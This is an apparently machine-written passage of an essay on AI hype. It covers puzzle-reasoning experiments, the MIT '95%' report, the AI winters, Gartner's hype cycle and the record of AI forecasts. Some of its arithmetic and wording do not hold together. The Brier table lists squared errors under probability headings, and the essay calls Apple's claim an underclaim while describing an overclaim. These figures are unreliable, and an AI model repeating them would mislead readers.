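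Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two disputed experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and found fault with both sides. They asked for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time to remove length as an obstacle, but the model still began to fail at around 8 disks. It solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which is long but easy, and struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three.

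#### Small errors over many moves

A sudden collapse in accuracy need not mean that a model has stopped reasoning. If it gets each move right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of completing *m* moves without a mistake is 0.99ᵐ. That is 28% for 7 disks, 8% for 8 disks and less than 1% for 9. Accuracy falls abruptly because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, even though the model is just as good at each one. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this idea on a 10-disk puzzle with shuffled labels, so that models couldn't recite a memorised answer. Accuracy collapsed as in Apple's experiment, and the curve fitted an accumulation of small random errors.

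Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the same reasoning to eliminate the collapse. They gave each move to a separate model call, discarded answers that showed signs of trouble, such as bad formatting, and kept asking until one answer led the others by a fixed number of votes. With 20 disks, the system made more than a million moves without a mistake, and small models without special reasoning training were good enough. Because the researchers had divided the task into steps themselves, the result shows that models can reliably carry out a procedure, not that they can devise one.

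Random errors don't explain everything Apple found. With a constant error rate, the number of disks shouldn't affect how far a model gets before failing, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with 10 disks and failed before move 50 with 12.

#### How newer models do

Newer models can solve much harder puzzles before they collapse. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models on nine kinds of puzzle. On the more demanding ones, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models Apple had tested, typically broke down between the first and third levels of difficulty, while GPT-5 Pro solved most kinds up to the fifth or sixth. According to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Corrêa and colleagues obtained valid plans for as many as 477 blocks in block-stacking, another of Apple's puzzles. The longest valid plan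 in any of their puzzles had 1,194 steps. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems in a hard block-stacking set, while two conventional planning programs solved 22 and 13 within a five-minute limit.

The critics' best recent evidence is in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), which tested two leading models, Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8, on logic-circuit problems of increasing depth. Without tools, Sol solved all ten problems at depth 15 and Opus solved six. At depth 127 each solved 3 out of 100, and at depth 255 Sol solved one and Opus none. When the models could run code, Sol's accuracy at the greatest depth rose to at least 88%.

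Apple's researchers were right that models working without tools break down on long exact calculations, and this was still true of much stronger models. They underclaimed when they presented this as a possible barrier to reasoning in general. People also lose track of a thousand-move puzzle when they work it out in their heads, so they write the steps down. Apple's maths exam analogy is reasonable for judging what a model can do unaided, but most newspaper readers wanted to know what AI can do, and the AI systems they use can run code.

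### The 95% report

In July 2025, Aditya Challapally and three colleagues at Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab, released a report called *The GenAI Divide*. It said that companies had spent $30–40 billion on generative AI and that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" (quoted in the University of Rochester's *AI Use in the Workplace*). Elsewhere, the report said more carefully that 5% of integrated pilots were extracting millions, while most had "no measurable P&L impact", meaning no measurable effect on profit and loss (quoted in Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'*, 2025).

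A company may have a return it can't measure, so "zero" went beyond the evidence. Headline writers then replaced "zero" with "fail".

The method could not support a figure as precise as 95%. Estrada (2025), in a Fortune newsletter that did much to spread the number, said it was based on 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. The report itself describes interviews at 52 organisations, survey answers from 153 senior leaders and a review of more than 300 public AI projects. It warns that its success rates came from interviewees and not from company accounts. For specialised AI tools, the report found that 60% of organisations had considered one, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into regular use. The 95% therefore includes organisations that never tried such a tool, and among those that ran a pilot, about one in four succeeded.

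The rest of the report was far more favourable to AI. Fortune (2025) reported the day after Estrada's article that employees at more than 90% of the companies were using personal chatbot accounts for work, though only 40% of companies had paid for official ones. The Law Gazette, a magazine for English solicitors, highlighted a corporate lawyer who preferred a $20-a-month chatbot to the $50,000 contract-analysis tool her employer had bought. According to the report, companies were buying the wrong products. It recommended systems that learn from feedback, and Project NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents. This is the ordinary academic motive again, to present existing tools as poor beside the approach that the researchers favour.

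On 19 August, the day after Estrada's article, Nvidia's shares fell about 3.5% and those of the software company Palantir fell more than 9%. Several news outlets named the report among the causes. But a few days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that investors were overexcited about AI, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the report.

The report's defenders can point out that profit is a stricter test of AI's value than employees' enthusiasm. Given the results of METR's first trial, the fact that employees liked chatbots in 2025 was weak evidence that their employers were benefiting. A report saying that most companies could not yet find a return in their accounts would have been useful and probably correct.

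## Did broken promises cause the AI winters?

Wilson and McDermott both warned that AI researchers would lose funding and reputation if they exaggerated. The warning draws on a familiar story in which researchers promised thinking machines, failed to deliver them, and disappointed governments stopped paying. The slump that followed is known as an AI winter, a period in which funding for AI and belief in it fall sharply. Popular histories usually list two, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993.

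The claim that broken promises caused the AI winters doesn't separate the size of the promises from the failure to deliver. A research programme that promised little and produced nothing would lose its grants too. If overclaiming caused the winters, there should be evidence that funders cut back because results fell short of what researchers had led them to expect, and fields that promised just as much but delivered should have avoided the cuts. Machine translation is the best-documented case, and its collapse came before anyone spoke of AI winters.

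### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed English translations a few seconds later. The New York Times reported it on the front page the next morning. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, thought that machine translation had probably never had wider or more influential publicity.

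Léon Dostert, who ran the language institute at Georgetown University, organised the demonstration. He had been Eisenhower's interpreter during the war and had set up the simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials. In 1952 he went to the first conference on machine translation as a sceptic but left convinced that the field needed a practical demonstration. He knew Thomas Watson of IBM, and they agreed to work together. The linguist Paul Garvin devised the rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM programmed them.

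The system had a dictionary of 250 Russian stems and endings, each with one or two English equivalents and a few numerical codes. It had six rules for acting on the codes. The stem *ugl-*, for example, could mean "coal" or "angle". Its code made the program check the next entry, which was the word's ending. The program printed "angle" if the ending was *-a* and "coal" if it was *-ya*. Another rule swapped two words, so that *gyeneral mayor* became "major general". The rules covered only neighbouring entries, and the program had no representation of nouns, verbs or clauses.

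Dostert's team gave the machine just over 60 sentences. About 40 concerned organic chemistry and repeated a few patterns, such as "They obtain gasoline out of crude oil" and "Gasoline is obtained out of crude oil". With a bigger dictionary, the program could have handled many more sentences like these. The other 20 or so dealt with law, politics, military matters and other subjects, and Hutchins concluded that the team had written dictionary entries and codes specifically to make them work. Journalists preferred these, and quoted lines such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". No sentence in either group was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause.

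Members of the Georgetown group later denied rigging anything, arguing that the program really ran and produced the translations from rules. Hutchins accepted this defence only for the chemistry sentences.

### The forecast and the headlines

IBM's *701 Translator* (1954), the press release for the event, gave reporters material for both an optimistic story and a cautious one. IBM called the result "an unqualified success" but also only "a scientific sample". Dostert called it "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. He stressed that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get an English one out, but predicted that in "five, perhaps three years" electronic translation in important areas of several languages "may well be an accomplished fact". He also estimated that translating scientific and technical writing in general might need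 as many as 100 rules.

The forecast says "may well", so it could be defended as a guess that went wrong. The estimate of 100 rules is harder to defend, because the team had chosen its sentences in advance and fitted six rules to them. That gave almost no information about how many rules would be needed for text the team hadn't chosen. A year later Dostert wrote that the experiment had produced "spontaneous, authentic, and clear translation". Given the evidence at the time, this was overclaiming.

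The press reported both the release's forecast and its caveat about books. The Jamestown Post-Journal (1954), a local paper in New York State, printed parts of the release almost word for word, including the caveat, and Kenny (1954) included both in the Christian Science Monitor. IBM's Cuthbert Hurd made a further promise to Plumb (1954) of the New York Times, saying that the company would design a special translating machine, which should be ready in three to five years. Newsweek (1954) was less enthusiastic, reporting that scientists who had thought about the problem found the machine disappointingly slow.

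Headlines tended to leave out the caveats. *Georgetown-IBM experiment*, a list of the press coverage, includes "'Robot brain' translates Russian into King's English" from Washington and "Electronic translations possible in five years" from Toronto, although a Canadian engineering magazine asked "Can machines really translate from one language to another?" Other machine translation researchers were scathing. They disliked conducting research through newspapers and the fuss over an obviously incomplete system, and they suspected that the machine had simply stored whole sentences.

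Despite the publicity, Georgetown got no official support for more than two years. Soviet scientists had read about the demonstration, and by early 1956 they had a prototype modelled largely on it. That June the US National Science Foundation gave Dostert a grant, which people at the time attributed to the Soviet interest. The Foundation's money came from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), whose director, Allen Dulles, was a good friend of Dostert's. The demonstration helped, but so did the Cold War and a personal connection. Georgetown hired more than twenty researchers, who studied the 1954 coding scheme for a few months and abandoned it.

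### The ALPAC report

Hutchins thought that funders over the following years were too generous and asked too few questions. In 1964 the agencies that had paid for the research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, examined the committee's November 1966 report in detail. A surprising amount of the report is about human translators.

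The committee decided at the outset to judge machine translation purely by its practical use, and it considered only the US government's need to read Russian. It found no shortage of translators. The government had no vacant translating posts, and one federal service had 4,000 translators under contract but used about 300 in an average month. Scientists could learn to read Russian papers in 200 hours or less. "There is no emergency in the field of translation", the committee wrote.

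Machine translation was also slow and expensive, because people had to correct the output. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division took 109 days to process a document with its machine system, while outside contractors took at least 65. Skipping the corrections saved labour, but people then took about twice as long to read the document, and the committee calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. By the same arithmetic, raw machine output would have been cheaper for a document with a handful of readers, and the committee complained that some translated journals had very few.

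The 1954 demonstration damaged the case for later systems. The committee printed recent samples from four systems, followed by twelve of the 1954 sentences, and pointed out that the older translations were easier to read. It concluded that early results on simple or selected text had been "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins called the comparison perhaps a major flaw, because the Georgetown system could translate only its own sentences, whereas the newer ones worked on text that nobody had prepared for them, and two of the four were still experimental.

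ALPAC also reported that the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related subjects. Hutchins put the figure for American research on machine translation at perhaps $12–13 million. The larger sum included money for conferences, a British research unit, linguistics that had little to do with translation, ALPAC itself and probably a good deal of computer equipment.

According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial US funding for some twenty years. His own dates show that the decline had started well before the report.

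| University | End of the project or its funding |
|---|---|
| Washington | 1962 |
| Michigan | 1962 |
| Georgetown | 1963 |
| Harvard | 1964 |
| *ALPAC reports* | *1966* |
| Wayne State | 1972 |
| Texas | 1975 (revived in 1978 with money from Siemens) |

Exaggerated claims in 1954 helped machine translation win funding and gave ALPAC an unfair standard to judge it by, but they probably did not decide the outcome. ALPAC cared only about practical use, translators were plentiful, and corrected machine output cost more than human translation. The committee would most likely have reached the same conclusion even if Dostert had never spoken to the press. Hutchins agreed that ALPAC was right to be sceptical about quality.

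The public concluded from ALPAC's report that machine translation was hopeless, which was more than the committee had found. ALPAC wrote that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", which was reasonable for general scientific text in 1966. It also asked the government to keep supporting research on language and computers. But for years, Hutchins wrote, an interest in machine translation was almost shameful. Work continued in Europe and Japan. One of the four systems whose output the committee had presented as discouraging was a forerunner of SYSTRAN, which became a long-lived commercial translation program.

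### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

AI researchers were making much bolder promises by then. In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and the US Navy, which paid for his work, presented the perceptron, an early neural network that learned by adjusting the connections between simulated neurons. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to one day walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations".

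In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh quotes Simon's forecast and adds that computer scientists made overly optimistic predictions about graphics, databases and communication by computer in the same years. No winter followed in those fields, and the technology eventually met and surpassed the predictions.

Neural networks fell out of favour in good part because of their rivals within AI. The leaders of the field preferred programs that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules, and people trained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford wrote the early textbooks. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook covered neural networks in two sentences, on the grounds that none of the attempts to build learning programs from a random network had "met with any degree of success". Poor results don't justify dismissing a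 whole approach so quickly, and today's language models are neural networks.

The usual story of the first winter centres on James Lighthill, a British applied mathematician. In a 1973 report for the UK's Science Research Council, he divided AI into practical automation, computer studies of the brain, and work meant to connect the two, mostly by building robots. He approved of automation and brain studies but thought the connecting work had achieved little, and he doubted whether "the whole concept of AI as an integrated field of research" was valid. One of his reasons was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program has to search grows so quickly with the size of the problem that a faster computer barely helps. After the report, British funding for basic AI research quickly dried up, according to *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025).

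In the broken-promises account, an impartial outsider compared the promises with the results. Lighthill presented *Artificial Intelligence* as a lay person's view, formed after two months of reading and talking to researchers. But Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, went through Lighthill's papers and found that the research council had given the supposedly independent Lighthill "a preliminary steer". Agar also argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. Work on general-purpose robots was always likely to fail that test, whatever its promoters had said about it.

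Haigh writes that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI laboratory in Britain. Its staff were already quarrelling over administration and access to computers, and the laboratory wanted expensive new machines from the United States. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, one of its leading scientists, sided with Lighthill in the published debate. In 1982 Lighthill wrote that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while "Michie moved to the sidelines".

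Hype played some part in this. Bushell says the council worried that British AI wasn't delivering the promised results, and Agar quotes the sociologist James Fleck, who thought a "surfeit of publicity" had helped turn other Edinburgh departments against the laboratory. Still, the council's doubts about cost and Lighthill's view of useful science would have hurt the laboratory even if it had promised much less.

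American laboratories had a different problem. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) had given MIT and Stanford generous grants without competitive review or specific deliverables. During the Vietnam War, Congress became concerned that the military had too much power over university research, and in 1973 it barred the agency from funding work without a direct military purpose. AI researchers who lost money under this rule would have lost it even if all of Simon's forecasts had been on schedule. Haigh finds it unclear whether Lighthill's attack on one British laboratory contributed to cuts elsewhere.

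Haigh doubts that there was a general AI winter. SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, when the winter was supposedly at its worst, it had 3,500, or one in eleven ACM members. Total ACM membership grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Phrases containing "artificial intelligence" also became more common in books throughout the decade.

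These figures measure interest, but an AI winter is partly a fall in funding. Joining an interest group costs very little, so SIGART's membership could have tripled while grants shrank. Haigh accepts that the famous laboratories may well have suffered, and suggests that their leaders, who gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs, shaped how everyone else remembered the decade. The evidence fits a severe cut in Britain, tighter conditions at a few rich American laboratories and steady growth nearly everywhere else. The claim that broken promises caused the first AI winter is therefore partly wrong about both the cause and how widespread the winter was.

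### The boom and bust of the 1980s

The second winter is much better documented. It followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge in the form of rules. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a doctor or a chemist, wrote down candidate rules, ran them on test cases and went back to the expert whenever the program got one wrong. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the method's leading promoter, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a high-functioning professional. The showpiece was XCON, which started with 480 rules and configured orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

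Public money followed, driven by fear of Japan. The Japanese government had launched a large project to build a "fifth generation" of computers, and Feigenbaum led a campaign to present it as a grave economic threat. He and Pamela McCorduck published a book on the subject in 1983. Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that Feigenbaum warned that only massive public investment in expert systems would stop Japan from overtaking the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles. His warning may have been sincere, but he also cofounded three companies in the field, which stood to benefit from that investment.

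In the same year, DARPA started its Strategic Computing Initiative. The agency sold the programme to Congress by promising direct military uses, including self-driving vehicles. Its planners assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and needed only faster hardware, though nobody had shown this. Like Dostert, they assumed that methods that worked on selected problems would work on any.

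Some researchers anticipated trouble. In 1984 Drew McDermott, who had complained about wishful mnemonics eight years earlier, introduced a conference panel called "The Dark Ages of AI". The worst case, which McDermott described but thought unlikely, was that the autonomous vehicles would fail, Japan's project would go nowhere, every start-up would go bust, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects because nobody would fund anything connected with AI. McDermott said some people called this "the AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

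By the end of the 1980s, the slump was happening much as described. DARPA gave up on its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing money towards high-performance numerical calculation. Companies closed their AI groups. Mentions of AI in books fell through the 1990s and by 2010 were less than a third of their peak. Neural network researchers used labels such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition" for their work. The slump may have been largely confined to Britain and the United States, because AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

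There is a strong case that overclaiming contributed here. Congress had paid for vehicles, and companies had bought software because of claims about what it could replace. But Haigh also points to other causes. The Reagan administration was cutting budgets, and DARPA's new leaders preferred other kinds of computing even though speech recognition, one of the initiative's projects, had gone well.

Expert systems also had a practical defect that more modest sales claims wouldn't have fixed. They were supposed to replace experts, but they needed new experts to keep their rules up to date. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its systems. Even if each had cost $100,000 a year, the total would have been about $6 million, so DEC still came out well ahead by its own figures. Few other companies could sustain a team like that, and the boom had made AI specialists scarce and expensive.

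Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas that many people doubted, led to impressive prototypes, and were sold by start-ups close to universities. Companies found databases indispensable, and Oracle grew into one of the world's most successful businesses. Expert systems faded because most customers couldn't profit from them. Bold promises preceded both results, so they can't explain the difference on their own. They do help explain the size of the fall, because fewer companies would have bought expert systems without the promises.

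AI was also unusually vulnerable to its sponsors' disappointment. For its first few decades, Haigh writes, the field depended on expensive computers, a few well-connected laboratories and a handful of government sponsors, and it produced little that anyone else would buy. Its leaders had to keep persuading those sponsors that a breakthrough was close, which gave them a reason to overclaim. Because the sponsors were so few, one agency's change of mind could do a lot of damage.

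### Do expectations follow a regular cycle?

AI's two slumps and recovery look like a pattern that Gartner's hype cycle, introduced in 1995, has made famous. The chart rises from a "technology trigger" to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment", then climbs a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity". In Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, an analyst places generative AI in the trough.

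Despite its name, the chart shows a single rise, fall and recovery. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) explains it as the sum of a bell-shaped curve for early expectations and an S-shaped curve for the technology's growing maturity. The sum has a peak, a dip and a plateau only if the bell has mostly fallen before the S has climbed far. If a technology matures quickly enough, there is hardly any trough. If it never matures, the curve falls and stays down. Using the chart therefore means assuming that the technology will mature and that it will take a while, which are the two things an investor would most like to know.

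*A simple interpretation* found little experimental support for the model in the literature, and joked that its success seemed to justify its validity. More than a decade later, *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) still found few systematic tests. Researchers have tried to trace the curve by counting news articles, scientific papers, web searches and website visits. These counts measure how much attention a technology gets, whether people are excited or appalled by it.

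Direct checks have found little support for the hype cycle model. Dedehayir and Steinert looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and reported "incongruences" in *The hype cycle model* (2016). The investor Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of Gartner's charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016). Of the technologies on the first chart, object-oriented programming became so common that people rarely notice it, "emergent computing" disappeared, and speech recognition took decades longer than people expected.

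The Economist extended Mullany's work in 2024 and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide use. Many others spread without a slump. It also estimated that six in ten technologies that fall into the trough never come out. Together, the two estimates imply that only about half of all technologies enter the trough. Anyone who has seen Gartner's chart would expect much better odds of recovery, since its line always rises again.

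These tests rely on Gartner's judgement about where each technology belongs and which ones to include, so a technology that spreads quietly may never appear. In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) avoided this problem by following three cases separately: internet telephone calls, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity. They concluded that patterns of hype "vary a lot".

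Some critics call the hype cycle a folk theory, meaning that people plan by it as a rule of thumb. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that it can mislead decision-makers because it leaves out most of what determines whether a technology succeeds. Its defenders could reply that managers need only a reminder that early enthusiasm is usually excessive. It is harmless as a reminder, but Gartner draws it as a curve and places each technology at a point on it, which implies a forecast.

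Whether generative AI has disappointed people depends on whose expectations you measure. In 2025 a Gartner analyst said that many company bosses were sliding into the trough of disillusionment. The Economist's *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment* reported this alongside OpenAI's figure of some 800 million people using ChatGPT every week, twice as many as in February. Bosses were disappointed with their own projects while the public was quickly adopting the technology. Gartner (2026) reports that 17% of organisations have deployed AI agents and more than 60% expect to within two years, but it predicts that companies will cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027.

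The history of AI also fits the curve badly. The curve shows the same technology falling into the trough and climbing out, but expert systems never recovered, and it was mainly the name "AI" that did. AI became fashionable again in the 2010s because of neural networks, the approach that the textbooks of the 1980s had dismissed.

### How promises move money

Some scholars, in a field called the sociology of expectations, study what expectations about a technology make people do rather than whether they are accurate. They call expectations "performative", meaning that stating them changes the world they describe. In 1993, Harro van Lente, one of the field's founders, described a promise-requirement cycle. A researcher makes a broad promise, which attracts money and gives the researcher room to work. Once others have accepted the promise, the researcher has to deliver on it.

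Dostert's forecast for machine translation was wrong, but it reached Moscow, and the Soviet response helped unlock CIA money for Georgetown. In 1966, ALPAC treated the output of the 1954 demonstration as a standard the field should already have passed. Feigenbaum's warning about Japan had a similar effect. Japan's project disappointed, so the threat was much smaller than he had said, but by then the US government and industry had already spent money in response.

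Discouraging claims can also help bring about what they predict. After the ALPAC report, American researchers who might have worked on machine translation chose other fields, which made the report's gloomy forecast more likely to come true in the United States. Researchers in Europe and Japan, where the report had less influence, kept making progress. The comparison is imperfect because Europe also had a greater need for translation, but it suggests that underclaims can delay a technology, just as overclaims can attract funding for one.

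Vague promises also tend to last longer than specific ones. Drawing on van Lente and colleagues, Belsunces Gonçalves argues that a technology with broad or ill-defined uses can change direction after a disappointment, whereas a single-purpose technology has difficulty recovering. Anyone could compare a machine's English translation with a human's, but "artificial intelligence" could mean theorem-proving in one decade and expert systems in the next, so the failure of one did not rule out the other. Belsunces Gonçalves also notes that hype creates the impression of a rapidly closing window of opportunity. Feigenbaum's campaign created that impression, and so does talk of a race to AGI.

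A weakness of the theory is that it can fit almost any outcome. Its proponents can say that a promise helped create a technology if it arrives, and that the promise still influenced funding if it doesn't. A test would have to show that a field with similar prospects but quieter advocates received less money, and the history of AI offers no clean example. Expectations also cannot substitute for engineering. DARPA's funding and Congress's enthusiasm did not produce a vehicle that could drive itself in the 1980s.

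They did fund attempts, though. Some of the vehicle money went to Carnegie Mellon University's Navlab, whose work Haigh calls an important foundation for later developments. Even so, DARPA overclaimed when it made its promise to Congress, and researchers built on Navlab's work long after the programme that funded it had shut down.

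## How accurate have practitioners' forecasts been?

Dostert's forecast of "five, perhaps three years" and Simon's forecast of 25 years are famous because they were wrong. Histories rarely mention forecasts that came true without fuss, so a list of notorious failures can't show how often practitioners are wrong. Measuring that requires many forecasts, collected before anyone knew the outcomes, and a rule for scoring them.

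### Scoring a forecast

The most common rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised in 1950 to grade weather forecasts. For *N* events it is

BS = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event *i*, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, the worst possible score is 1, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

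The five events below and their outcomes are real, but the three forecasters are invented. The optimist gave every event a 90% chance, the sceptic 10% and the hedger 50%.

| Event | Happened? | Optimist | Sceptic | Hedger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
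| OpenAI and Anthropic together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| AI scores 85% on a leading software-repair test by mid-2025 | No | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| AI is smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | No | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.33** | **0.49** | **0.25** |

The hedger scores better than the optimist, even though saying 50% for every event gives no information. A better forecaster, who gave 80% to the three events that happened and 20% to the other two, would have scored 0.04. Whoever chooses the events can also strongly influence the ranking. Without the software test, the optimist's score improves to 0.21 and beats the hedger's. This optimist beats the hedger whenever more than 70% of the events happen.

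Because the score squares the error, a forecaster who gives probability *p* to an event whose true chance is *q* has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Forecasters can't reduce the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so they gain nothing by sounding more or less confident than they are.

Predictions of human-level AI rarely come with what is needed to score them, which is a probability, a clear definition and a deadline that has passed, so researchers have had to study them in cruder ways.

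### Predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They reported that experts' predictions contradicted each other and looked no different from those of non-experts or from old predictions that had already failed.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the public dataset has no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how each person arrived at the prediction, where one possible entry was "expert authority". As a result, Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted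 the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everybody else | 13% | 50% |
| All predictions | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups do seem to differ. People who had chosen to work on AGI expected it soonest, perhaps because optimists are more likely to make that choice. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* names this as one of two plausible biases towards early dates. The other is that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

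In 1973 Donald Michie, whose Edinburgh laboratory was damaged by Lighthill's report, asked researchers when machines would reach roughly human-level intelligence. Most answered 50 years or more, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). That put the date at 2023 or later, a far better forecast than Simon's. Ordinary researchers were more cautious than the field's spokesmen, whom the public had mostly heard from.

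### Surveys of researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed people who publish at leading machine-learning conferences, including researchers who would never volunteer a prediction. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, which asked about high-level machine intelligence, defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows the date by which each survey's combined answers gave a 50% chance of reaching that point.

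| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2058 |
| 2019 (a separate survey) | newly contacted researchers | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 2047 |

The apparent stability of forecasts before 2023 is partly misleading. The 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), asked about an easier target, machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks, yet the forecast date hardly moved. Among people who had also answered in 2016, the combined date moved later, from 2062 to 2076. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the forecast date moved 13 years earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that respondents also gave earlier dates for many narrower milestones over the same year.

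The forecast date depends heavily on the question asked. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. A job consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every job. But in 2023 the combined forecast was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. In 2022 the gap was 104 years. People may think of more obstacles when they picture a whole job. A journalist who reports that "experts expect human-level AI by 2047" could have reported 2116 from the same survey.

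The headline year also depends on analysts' choices, so it may be a year that no respondent gave. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement.

Nobody can judge the accuracy of these dates yet. The 2023 survey gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027, so if 2027 passes without it, that will be only weak evidence against the forecast. One narrower forecast has already failed. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a major unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium problem. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that their median answer was about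 2054. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026.

### Tournaments and panels

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity, giving probabilities for events with deadlines. Some were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

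AI did much better than either group expected on three benchmarks and at the Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to these results.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
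| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold standard by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no events, the superforecasters' Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' about 0.58. Both groups would have done far better by saying 50% each time. But the four outcomes are far from independent, so these scores are weak evidence of either group's general skill. Across the tournament the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither was consistently pessimistic about technology. For example, they expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

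The typical participant was much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but did not beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". Those rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it did not beat the trend rule either.

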